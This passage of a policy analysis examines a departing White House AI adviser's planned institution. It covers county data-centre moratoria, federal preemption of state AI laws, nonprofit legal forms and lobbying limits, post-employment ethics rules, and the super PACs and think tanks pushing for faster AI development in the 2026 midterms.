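SemiAnalysis had already given a good example of what technical staff can do. In spring 2026 a claim spread that half of the data centre capacity due that year faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced it to a Bloomberg article on Chinese electrical parts, which other outlets had retold more dramatically. They advised going through every individual filing instead, which is slow and needs people who can tell from a permit or an equipment order when a site will open.

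The government was also short of people with technical expertise. Axios reported in June that Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, planned to leave, which would deplete that expertise further. An outside body could lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets some nonprofits assign employees to federal agencies temporarily. It could also do things an agency can't easily do, such as publish a draft bill without White House clearance or help a county with its zoning code.

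Outsiders can't order a company to hand over data, and engineers without security clearances could not work on the hacking tests that Trump ordered in June 2026, because those tests are classified. The institution would also have had competition from the AI Now Institute, whose *Local Interventions*, written for opponents of data centres, already offers towns and counties several legal ways to stop or slow construction.

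### A county considers a moratorium

Suppose a developer wants to build a 200-megawatt data centre in a county whose residents are demanding a one-year pause. The commissioners could follow recent examples from other counties. Palm Beach County, Florida, gave itself a year to research and draft rules (Dorsainvil, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*). Anne Arundel County, Maryland, exempted expansions of existing sites from its moratorium (Gellman, 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*). Durham County, North Carolina, exempted projects smaller than 100,000 square feet from its pause (Platt, 2026, *Durham County Pauses Hyperscale Data Centers*).

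A technical policy team could start by checking whether the pause would delay this project. If the utility needs three years to supply the power, a one-year moratorium might not delay the developer and would still give the county time to write rules. The team could also improve the exemptions. Floor area is a poor guide to a data centre's impact, because a building of 90,000 square feet might draw a few megawatts or several dozen, depending on how tightly the owner packs the servers. New York's limit in megawatts is closer to what the county cares about.

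The commissioners should also check what they are being asked to approve. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) points to guidance from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, on spotting data centre applications behind vague labels such as "light industrial". An engineer would look at the size of the power request.

Data centre noise is easy to estimate roughly. The AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use* recommends at least half a mile (2,640 feet) between a data centre and the nearest residential property line, and calls the 500 feet required by Tempe, Arizona, the strongest rule passed anywhere. Sound from a small outdoor source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so going from 500 feet to half a mile cuts it by about 14 decibels, which most people would hear as less than half as loud. But a circle with a 500-foot radius covers about 18 acres,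 while one with a half-mile radius covers about 500, so the longer distance might rule out every site in a built-up county. Hills, wind and rows of cooling fans also affect the noise, and a proper study would measure their effects.

The team could do the same for electricity bills. Suppose the new lines and substations add $20 million a year to the costs of a utility that serves 200,000 households. If the data centre never opens and households pay the whole cost, each pays $100 a year. If the developer has signed a contract to cover 80% of the cost however little power it uses, each household would pay at most $20 a year. The county can't impose that contract, because the state commission sets the rates, but it could argue for one before the commission.

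Cooling a data centre by evaporation saves electricity but uses a lot of water, while sealed systems mostly do the reverse. A farmer in Durham told Platt that she had struggled through the recent drought with help from a cistern the county had helped pay for. Engineers could estimate how much water a data centre would draw on the driest day of such a summer, but that estimate would not settle whether the farm or the data centre should have the water.

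The same goes for most of what residents argue about at hearings: whether tax revenue makes up for a changed landscape, how much noise is tolerable, and whether they trust the developer. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban on data centres, according to McGuireWoods. Better noise estimates would hardly have reversed that vote. A county might also discount advice from a team whose reported purpose was to support the administration's AI plans, even if its calculations were correct.

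### "A clear path" to the benefits

This was the vaguest of Krishnan's aims. It addressed a political problem, the public worry about jobs and power prices that The Information had described. The Monterey Park vote is strong evidence of feeling in one city, though about data centres rather than AI in general. The issue seems to have mattered less to voters nationally. AI was rarely the headline issue in the November midterm campaigns, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

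A "clear path" could mean policies that help people use AI. The White House's March framework, for example, asks Congress to add AI training to existing education and apprenticeship programmes, and to give small businesses grants, tax incentives and technical help. Land-grant universities, which are public universities that traditionally give practical advice to farmers and local firms, would run demonstration projects.

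It could also mean giving people a share of the money. In 2025 the office of Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed an AI Horizon Fund, with support from the AI industry, to invest in workers and infrastructure. Kelly argued that families and small businesses should not pay for the demand that data centres put on the grid.

Engineers would be more useful for the first approach. They could, for example, build a tool that helps a small firm handle its permits or a public office answer benefit claims, then measure the time saved and the mistakes made. An outside body could run such a trial in a few towns and publish the result even if the tool failed. An agency that had championed the tool might be slower to do so. The framework also calls for federal studies of how AI changes the tasks within jobs, and engineers could test which of those tasks current systems do well.

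A successful trial would not show where workers who had lost their jobs would find new ones. Congress and the states would still have to decide how much AI companies should pay towards the costs they create. An institution tied to the administration's plans would probably have favoured training and adoption over a levy on the industry.

### Help for allies

The programme to export the American AI stack has funding and the support of officials. At the India summit in February 2026, the White House announced new financing programmes at the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation, the State Department and the Small Business Administration, in addition to the World Bank fund. It also said that NIST, the federal standards institute, would help develop standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

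Kratsios presented this as a form of sovereignty in which partner countries would build their own services on American technology and keep sensitive data within their borders, without trying to make everything themselves. These announcements set up channels for money and advice, but a ministry or hospital abroad still has to turn that support into a working system.

An outside team of engineers could help most with that last step. A hospital that buys an AI package needs a model that handles the local language, a reliable power supply, a safe connection to patient records and someone who can fix faults. The new technology branch of the Peace Corps is supposed to supply volunteers for such work. Outside engineers could come in before the purchase to test the package on local cases and check that the data stays in the country. They could also tell the buyer if a cheaper system would be enough,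 which the companies selling the package have little reason to do.

But allies also have to believe that Washington will not cut off their access. The June dispute over export controls on Anthropic led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was soon discussing wider access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit. A health minister who saw this would want a guarantee of continued service, which no think tank could give.

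### Preemption in Congress

Congress had still not passed a law to override state AI laws by the end of November 2026, although Republicans had been trying for more than a year. A proposed federal moratorium on these laws failed in 2025. In November 2025, House leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump issued his executive order a few weeks later.

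The administration then tried to override some state AI laws without Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, so the administration gained no precedent to use against other states.

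In Congress, the most important work came from two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By July they had the FRONTIER Act, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and pass a yearly independent audit, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The very largest would also need a licensed outside verifier. In return, states could impose no new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting.

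The bill targets laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for people and companies that use AI. The bill would therefore restrict states much less than the ban on state regulation of AI development that the White House sought in March. It would also let a new Commerce Department official write rules, although the White House had opposed creating a new rulemaking body for AI. An institution that supported "the administration's AI plans" would have had to decide whether those plans included this compromise.

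The terms then moved further from the White House's position. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could go beyond it. If the federal rule were one audit a year, a state could require two. This would protect people in states with weak laws, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which the administration set out to end. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

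Outside experts already influence these debates. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed for advanced models, but judged it harmful overall as written because it would override too many state laws. That kind of work mostly needs lawyers, while engineers matter more for thresholds and definitions, such as the limit of 10²⁶ operations.

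A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used to train a model by multiplying its parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. One trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the limit. But companies now also do a lot of training after this first stage. The FRONTIER Act would count later "substantial" modifications, and the new Commerce official would have 180 days to write the criteria for them. If the definition were too loose, a developer could reach dangerous capabilities in small steps, but if it were too strict, it would cover routine updates. Engineers could test candidate definitions on real training runs and show legislators which models each would cover. Legislators would still have to make the political choice of how much power to leave with the states.

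Winning on preemption would also have done little for data centres, because the White House's proposal left zoning to the states and the FRONTIER Act's three areas do not include siting. Krishnan's institution would still have had to persuade counties one at a time.

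## Who could pay for such an institution, and what would keep it independent?

As of early December 2026, the planned institution had no publicly known funder or formal tie to a company, university or existing think tank. Krishnan had not announced its legal form, which would largely determine who could pay for it, how much the public would learn about its funders and how freely it could lobby.

### Ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks and Musk

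Krishnan is close to several people who have both money and a stake in AI policy. He spent nearly four years as a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders make large political donations. The Revolving Door Project lists $12.5 million from each founder to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, in addition to their gifts to the pro-Trump committee. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The Next Web called the firm a significant force in shaping the administration's approach to AI.

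David Sacks recruited Krishnan to the White House. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, was aiming to raise a new $1 billion fund, according to 金融界. When far-right activists attacked Krishnan's appointment, Elon Musk, whom he had helped at Twitter, and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, backed it. Krishnan later helped broker early-access deals between the government and three companies, including Musk's xAI.

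Krishnan could easily ask these people for money, but their ties to him are not evidence that any of them offered to fund an institution. They also had less need of him because Andreessen Horowitz already lobbies in its own name and Sacks still had a formal role as co-chair of the president's science council.

It is also unclear whether Krishnan still has money in his old firm's funds. Partners who leave a venture firm often keep a share of the later profits. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees conflict-of-interest rules in the executive branch, lists two "certificates of divestiture" for him from 2025. These certificates let an official who must sell assets to avoid a conflict postpone capital gains tax by reinvesting the proceeds in holdings such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds. So Krishnan evidently had investments to sell, but the list does not name them or show what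 he kept.

A financial disclosure report would provide more information. Senior officials who file public reports must file a final one within 30 days of leaving, covering their assets and any arrangements for future jobs. Reports for White House Office staff can be requested through the White House's *Public Disclosures* page. An online search in early December found neither a report nor an ethics waiver for Krishnan.

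### Four legal forms

The institution could have been a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, an advocacy nonprofit under section 501(c)(4), a consulting company, or a policy team inside a venture firm.

| Form | Who may pay | What the public can see | Limit on lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Anyone, and US taxpayers can generally deduct their gifts | Yearly accounts, directors and top salaries, but usually not donors | A share of spending, up to $1 million a year under the expenditure test |
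| 501(c)(4) | Anyone, but without a charitable deduction | Much the same | None, if the lobbying serves the group's social welfare purpose |
| Consulting company | Its clients | Little, apart from any clients for whom it registers to lobby | None |
| Policy team in a venture firm | The firm, mainly out of the fees its investors pay | Lobbying reports, if the firm has to register | None |

A charity funded entirely by one billionaire would become a private foundation, which must publish its donors' names and pay a heavy tax on almost any lobbying. To count as a public charity, it generally needs at least a third of its support, measured over five years, to come from the public or the government, and one donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the total. If the billionaire gave all of a $10 million budget, only $200,000 would count.

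The institution could get around this in two ways. The IRS treats a new charity as a public charity for its first five years if the charity can show that it expects broad support. Money from another public charity also generally counts in full toward the public support test. This includes money from donor-advised funds, which are charity accounts whose holders recommend where the money goes. A backer who gave through such a fund would help the institution pass the test and would also keep his name out of its records.

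Public charities report their large donors to the IRS, but the public copy of the return leaves out the names. A 501(c)(4) no longer has to give the IRS its donors' names. Reporters can sometimes identify donors from the grants that private foundations publish, but an individual or company that gives directly may not appear in any public record.

Many advocacy organisations pair a 501(c)(3) charity with a 501(c)(4). The charity does research with tax-deductible gifts, and the 501(c)(4) lobbies with other money. They can share staff and offices if they keep separate accounts and the charity does not subsidise the 501(c)(4)'s lobbying. This arrangement would have suited the institution that The Information's sources described, because most of its engineers' work would count as research but a campaign for preemption would not. A 501(c)(4) can also do some election work, as long as that is not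 its main activity, whereas a 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates.

A consulting company would be easier to set up, because it needs no approval from the IRS, and harder to scrutinize, because it publishes no accounts. If it lobbies for a client and earns more than about $3,500 a quarter from that work, it must register and name the client and the issues. But if it only advised a company on how to approach the White House, without making the approach itself, it could keep the client secret. It would also have the weakest claim to independence of the four, because a client who pays for advice can usually decide whether anyone else reads it.

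An in-house policy team would best fit the venture fund Krishnan was reported to be raising in October. Its budget would come out of the fund's management fee. At the customary 2% a year, a $500 million fund would provide $10 million a year for the whole firm, including salaries, rent and legal bills. Policy work can be cheap, though. The Revolving Door Project says Andreessen Horowitz spent $30,000 in 2023 lobbying Congress about health care AI, drug approval and related subjects. The team could publish honest research, but because a fund manager has a legal duty to his investors, it would struggle to justify work that made the fund's own companies less valuable.

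### How much lobbying could a charity do?

A 501(c)(3) can choose between two tests for how much it may lobby. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities, which the law doesn't define with a figure. Most charities that lobby seriously would do better to elect the expenditure test in section 501(h), which sets a limit in dollars.

If the institution spends $10 million a year on its charitable work, it may spend up to $650,000 on lobbying: 20% of the first $500,000 ($100,000), 15% of the next $500,000 ($75,000), 10% of the next $500,000 ($50,000), and 5% of the remaining $8.5 million ($425,000). That is six and a half times what Andreessen Horowitz reportedly spent on lobbying Congress in 2024. The allowance reaches its $1 million cap when a charity spends $17 million a year.

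A charity may spend no more than a quarter of its lobbying allowance, here $162,500, on "grassroots" lobbying, which urges the public to contact legislators. A charity that overspends pays a 25% tax on the excess. If its spending averages more than 50% over the limit across four years, it normally loses its tax exemption.

These limits are looser than they appear, because tax law defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation. Work on executive orders, export rules and agency guidance does not count. The institution's engineers could help the Commerce Department improve its export packages all year without using any of the $650,000. They could also publish a study that took a position on a bill, if it set out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to judge for themselves and did not urge them to contact legislators. And they could give technical advice to a congressional committee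 that asked for it in writing.

Asking a member of Congress to vote for the FRONTIER Act would count toward the tax limit on lobbying. So would asking county commissioners to reject a data centre moratorium, since the rule covers local ordinances too. The federal lobbying register, by contrast, excludes county politics but covers contacts with White House staff about executive orders. An institution could therefore be well within its tax limit and still have to register as a lobbying organisation.

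### What the law forbids a former official

Section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute, restricts former officials' contacts with the government when they act on someone else's behalf and intend to influence it. The statute would not stop Krishnan from founding an institute or a fund, but an institution with its own legal existence would normally count as someone else, even if he ran it.

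One part of the statute permanently bars every former executive branch employee from contacting the government on anyone else's behalf about certain matters. These are matters with specific parties, such as a contract, a grant or a lawsuit, in which the employee took part "personally and substantially". A two-year ban covers similar matters that were under the employee's official responsibility in their final year in government, even if they did not handle them.

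Most of what Krishnan did in the White House falls outside this ban. The AI Action Plan, the order against state laws and the framework for Congress were general policies with no specific parties. The early-access deals seem to fall under it, because Google, Microsoft and xAI were each party to one. If xAI gave money to the institution, Krishnan probably could not ask an official on xAI's behalf to relax the terms of its deal, in 2027 or ten years later. He could still lobby for a law that would make all such deals unnecessary.

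The cooling-off period is broader but applies only to senior staff. For one year, a former senior official may not contact his old department on anyone else's behalf to seek official action on any matter. For Krishnan, the year would run to the end of June 2027, and the ban would probably cover the whole Executive Office of the President, including the science office and the National Economic Council.

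Whether he counted as senior is unclear. Officials qualify either through certain kinds of appointment or through basic pay of at least 86.5% of a set rate, a threshold of about $195,230 in 2025. Krishnan is not on the staff salary list for 1 July 2025 (White House, 2025), which covers the White House Office, because he then worked for the science office, a separate unit. He reportedly moved in early 2026 to the National Economic Council, whose staff are on the list, but a list dated 1 July 2026 would have missed him by a day.

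The salaries of Krishnan's colleagues give a rough idea of whether his own pay was high enough to trigger a cooling-off period. At the council, Ryan Baasch earned $121,500 and the deputy director $155,000, both far below the threshold. Kevin Hassett, the council's head, earned $195,200, about $30 below it, although the law covers the president's top aides through their appointments. Some staff on loan from other agencies earned more, up to $225,700. If Krishnan's pay was similar to Baasch's and he had no special appointment, he had no cooling-off period.

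Krishnan received certificates of divestiture in 2025, so he was a regular government employee at the time. Special government employees, the temporary category to which Sacks belonged, are not eligible for them under tax law.

Even if the cooling-off period applied, Krishnan could still try to influence policy in many ways. If he wanted the president to change the export programme, he could argue for the change in articles and speeches, lobby members of Congress, or call the Commerce Department, since it was not his old department. He could also draft a memo for a colleague to send to the National Economic Council, as long as the colleague did not present it as coming from him. But he could not telephone the council himself on the institution's behalf.

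Joe Biden's ethics pledge had partly closed the gap that allowed behind-the-scenes work. Senior appointees who signed it promised that for a year they would not help others make lobbying contacts they could not make themselves. Trump revoked the pledge on his first day back in office.

Another restriction is relevant because of Krishnan's interest in allied countries. During the cooling-off year, a former senior official may not represent a foreign government before US officials, or even advise it privately on how to influence them. He could help an allied health ministry choose an AI system, but not advise it on how to get better terms from the US government. After that year, the foreign agent registration law might still require him to disclose such work.

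Rules of this kind depend on enforcement. In *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs*, Dylus-Yukins and Payne (2026) studied the reports that more than 140 federal offices must make on their ethics programmes, and found weaker compliance in 2025 and a persistent failure to report and prosecute violations. Their employer, the Campaign Legal Center, campaigns for stricter rules, and the finding concerns ethics programmes in general, not section 207 specifically. Still, a former official who was popular with the White House would probably have faced little risk of enforcement over a borderline phone call.

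### Outside adviser or special government employee?

Sacks's phrase "outside adviser" has no legal definition. It could mean someone officials occasionally call for informal advice. Such a person holds no office and draws no salary, and federal conflict-of-interest law does not apply to him. He can advise officials on a policy that would profit him without having to disclose his investments to them.

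A special government employee is a part-time or temporary official whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year, with or without pay. He may keep his outside job, but the main conflict-of-interest statute, section 208 of title 18, makes it a crime for him to take a substantial part in a matter that affects his own finances, unless he has a waiver or an exemption. The statute covers contracts, as well as rules aimed at a narrow group, such as the developers of the most advanced models, but not policy that affects the public at large.

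The status does not remove the conflict or guarantee openness. GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted in a 2026 review of DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting project, that these employees may have substantial outside interests that conflict with their duties. Fortune reported in 2024 that Sacks would not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly. He later received an ethics waiver, and a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) objected that nobody outside government could check the waiver's claims because his disclosure form was not public. An informal adviser would not need a waiver, so critics would not have even that document to challenge.

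Whether an adviser is a government employee depends on what he does, whatever the White House calls him. In 1977 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a man who informally advised the president was not an employee when he gave private advice, but was one when he coordinated government work on a particular issue. By that reasoning, Krishnan could tell Sacks what he thought of a draft order and remain a private citizen, but the White House should appoint him before he runs meetings of officials to negotiate its text.

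### Advising and investing at the same time

The planned institution would have raised these questions even without the venture fund, but the fund makes them more pressing. Suppose the fund owns 5% of a cybersecurity company worth $1 billion. Krishnan, as an informal adviser, tells Treasury officials that banks should use AI to search their software for flaws. The Treasury agrees, banks rush to buy such tools, and the company's value rises to $1.4 billion, adding $20 million to the value of the fund's stake. If Krishnan takes the customary 20% of profits, he gets $4 million of that gain.

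The advice may have been good, and he might have given it even without the stake. But the officials needed to know about the stake to judge how far to discount the advice. He might also learn from them which rules were coming and invest before his rivals heard. An institution would add a third role, since it could publish research recommending the policy.

Krishnan's defenders would answer that the government needs people like him. When he left, a White House statement quoted by PYMNTS praised his "immensely successful private sector career". Few career officials have run a large software product or know what an AI company can build in six months. An investor who sees the accounts of dozens of companies may give more balanced advice than a lobbyist for a single company. If the rules kept out everyone with money in the AI industry, the White House would lose many of the people who understand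 the industry best.

This is a strong argument for asking such people for advice, but it does little to justify letting them keep their interests private, since Krishnan would know just as much about software if officials knew what he owned. The prospective investor who talked to The Information also valued his policy experience. Selling that experience is legal, but it means that part of the fund's appeal rests on his closeness to government.

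The usual remedy is recusal, which means staying out of decisions where one has an interest. It works well for a contract or a grant, because Krishnan could decline to discuss any agency's purchase from a company in his portfolio. But an AI fund would have a stake in preemption, export controls, model testing and power supply, so recusing himself from general policy would leave him little to advise on. A workable compromise might be to recuse himself from decisions about particular companies and give officials a list of his holdings before he talked about anything broader.

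The institution could publish its donors even though the law does not require it. To be useful, the list would need amounts as well as names, and the institution would have to refuse money from a donor-advised fund unless the original giver agreed to be named. It could also cap each donor's share of the budget at, say, 10%. These steps would not reveal who had invested in Krishnan's fund. A company or rich individual who wanted his goodwill could invest in it instead of donating, so the institution would need to disclose which donors had also invested in it.

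An independent board would matter more than either, because someone has to enforce the other promises. Most of its members should have no income from Krishnan, his fund or the main donors, and they should be able to reject a gift or dismiss the director. A nonprofit must report on its yearly return how many of its directors are independent and whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but tax law does not require it to have one. The law forbids a charity from operating for its insiders' private benefit. If the institution overpaid Krishnan for office space, he would have to repay the excess and pay a tax of at least 25% on it, but research that happened to favour his companies would be much harder to challenge.

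Krishnan could avoid most of these problems by running the fund, letting someone else run the institution, and having no say over its research. The institution would still depend on the White House. Even if it publicly named every donor and had an excellent board, it might soften its findings because its engineers needed officials to keep inviting them in. If its purpose was to support the administration's AI plans, the most useful protection would be a written right for the engineers to publish their results without approval from Krishnan, the donors or the government.

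## Which groups already argue for faster AI development?

By the time Krishnan left the White House, several rich organisations were already pressing for the policies he had worked on. They usually call themselves pro-innovation groups, meaning they want fast AI development and few new rules. Critics dispute the label because it implies that anyone who wants safety rules is against innovation. The groups with the most money spend it on elections and advertising. Think tanks do most of the research, and they disagree with the administration surprisingly often.

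### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that it would follow David Sacks's position on regulation and support candidates from both parties. By April 2026, the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million.

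The network wants a national framework for AI, a phrase that NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Its method comes from Fairshake, the crypto super PAC. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), a group using this method raises a huge sum, uses it to punish candidates who favour rules the industry dislikes, and gives money to friends in both parties. A legislator who has watched a colleague lose this way may then drop a bill without the group spending anything on him.

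The ads don't have to mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one from Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, that praised a Utah candidate because he "fought back against MAGA". Another ad called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior".

The network's first results came in March, when Gober won his Texas primary after the network spent $750,000 on advertising. Two other Republicans it had supported with about $500,000 each also did well, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

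The network then tried to make an example of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, one of the state laws that preemption would weaken. Bores was running in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Together, they spent nearly 30% of all AI super PAC money in the 2026 elections. Bores lost, but the network's campaign had made him far better known, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate.

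After that it spent much less on candidates. In late October it had $34 million in cash but had spent only $7.4 million on general election races. It finished having spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, with just over $20 million left. Sledge found that only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people hated the data centre boom.

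The table shows the network's record in some of the closest and most expensive races. The figures come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), except those for North Carolina, which come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | What the network did | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Opposed Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million | Bores lost to another supporter of AI safety rules |
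| South Carolina, Senate | Supported Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st district | Supported Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Supported Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | $509,000 | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Florida 25th district | Supported Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won |

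The South Carolina figure includes money from Building the Future, a super PAC for data centres that the network's advocacy arm set up. White's count for that race, $4.1 million, is lower. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline", so at least some of the money gave Andrews a way to attack her.

A long list of wins in other seats would prove little, because crypto and AI super PACs often give to candidates who are certain to win, which rewards loyalty and improves the groups' win rate (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026, but White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won only 10 of its 18 competitive races.

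The losses are also weaker evidence than they look. Democrats won both chambers, and most Republicans in close races would have been in trouble with or without AI money. Nobody seems to have compared Graham with similar Republicans who had no such help, which would be necessary to tell whether the ads hurt her. There is better evidence of the backlash itself. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in important races. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

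### The advocacy groups

Surprisingly little of the money went to elections. In late October, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put direct spending on candidates by all pro-AI groups at just over $29 million, about a fifth of what Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised by April. Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) advocacy arm, probably held much of the rest. It had about $50 million in cash at the end of August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

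Build American AI uses advertising to show legislators that the public is on its side. In February it claimed 500,000 supporters, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* traces most of them to online ads that asked people to help America "beat China" by giving their contact details. The ads cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or roughly a dollar a name. The list is useful for sending emails to Congress, but people who responded to these ads may not care much about preemption.

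In August the group turned to data centres, announcing a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin that would spread to other states as their legislatures prepared bills for 2027. Its position was fairly moderate. It praised Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had paused new grid approvals, for insisting that data centre companies pay for their own infrastructure. The plan included money for research as well as advertising, though Axios did not report how much.

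Innovation Council Action is another 501(c)(4) and is much closer to Trump. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched it at the end of March 2026 with a plan to spend $100 million on the midterms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Leading the Future had also been spending money to support Democrats, and Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* explains that a second group was formed because Trump's allies were reportedly annoyed that not all of the industry's election money was going to promote his agenda.

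Sacks endorsed the new group and said it would "play a critical role" in advancing the administration's innovation agenda. So an outside organisation meant to promote Trump's AI policy already existed, and had the backing of Krishnan's closest ally in government, more than two months before Krishnan announced he was leaving. The group did not do very well. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found a defunct political committee and a YouTube video that hardly anyone watched. The $100 million was a claim about future spending, and it is unclear how much of it the group ever had.

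Both groups may also have paid for social media posts. Model Republic, a publication linked to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, examined posts by more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share pro-industry articles, some of which defended chip sales to China. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* cites one post that disclosed it was an ad and named Build American AI, but its evidence on Innovation Council Action consists of connections between campaigns. Most of the posts had no such disclosure, so it is hard to establish who paid for them.

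### The think tanks

Four think tanks come up repeatedly in Washington's arguments over AI and growth. All are 501(c)(3) charities that work mainly through papers, testimony and private briefings.

The America First Policy Institute is the group closest to the president. Officials from Trump's first term founded it in 2021, and several of its leaders joined his second cabinet. It has a sister 501(c)(4), America First Works, for political campaigning. The institute works on many subjects besides AI, and its main asset is its access to people in government.

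The Abundance Institute started in Utah in 2024, and its position is close to the hands-off policy of 2025. Neil Chilson, its head of AI policy, supported the federal moratorium on state AI laws proposed that year. He argues that governments should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the models alone. On that view, a state has little reason to require tests before a model's release, since nobody has yet used the model harmfully.

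The Foundation for American Innovation grew out of the Lincoln Network, which set out in 2014 to connect Silicon Valley with conservatives in Washington. Its staff are friendly to the industry but take the dangers of advanced AI more seriously than Krishnan's jibe about "doomerism" might suggest. Samuel Hammond, one of its economists, argued in 2024 for using a computing-power threshold to identify the few laboratories that should have to do safety testing and disclose information. The FRONTIER Act later used the same kind of threshold. Hammond has also called for tight controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

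Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded the Institute for Progress in 2022 to speed up scientific research, construction and new technology. Its large funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that also funds a good deal of AI safety research. Some of the institute's researchers have technical backgrounds, and it has done detailed work on the energy and data centre problems that Krishnan listed in his farewell post. In 2024 it proposed "special compute zones", where the government would speed up permits for data centres and their power plants and ask for better security in return.

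The institute and the White House disagree most clearly about chip exports. In 2025 the institute argued against selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, because the sales would shrink America's lead in computing power. Krishnan thought American companies needed the market share. Both want the United States to stay ahead, but they differ on whether China becomes more dangerous by buying American chips or by learning to do without them. The answer depends partly on how quickly Huawei can improve its chips and how many it can make, which engineers could help estimate.

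The think tanks disagree about what testing to require and from whom. Hammond's position implies a duty on a few large developers, while Chilson's implies almost none. The administration moved from Chilson's position towards Hammond's during 2026, but its June order kept the reviews voluntary. A think tank that simply followed the White House would have had to revise its papers within a year.

### The trade associations

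Companies also pay associations to argue for them. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, sues states over technology laws, mostly on free speech grounds. The Data Center Coalition represents companies that build and use data centres. The Chamber of Progress makes the industry's case to Democrats. Its head, Adam Kovacevich, told Fortune (2026) in June that it was too early to call any AI group's election strategy a complete success or failure.

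These associations can get technical help from their members, who employ thousands of engineers. But officials know who funds the associations, and an association finds it hard to recommend anything that would hurt a large member.

### Who opposes them?

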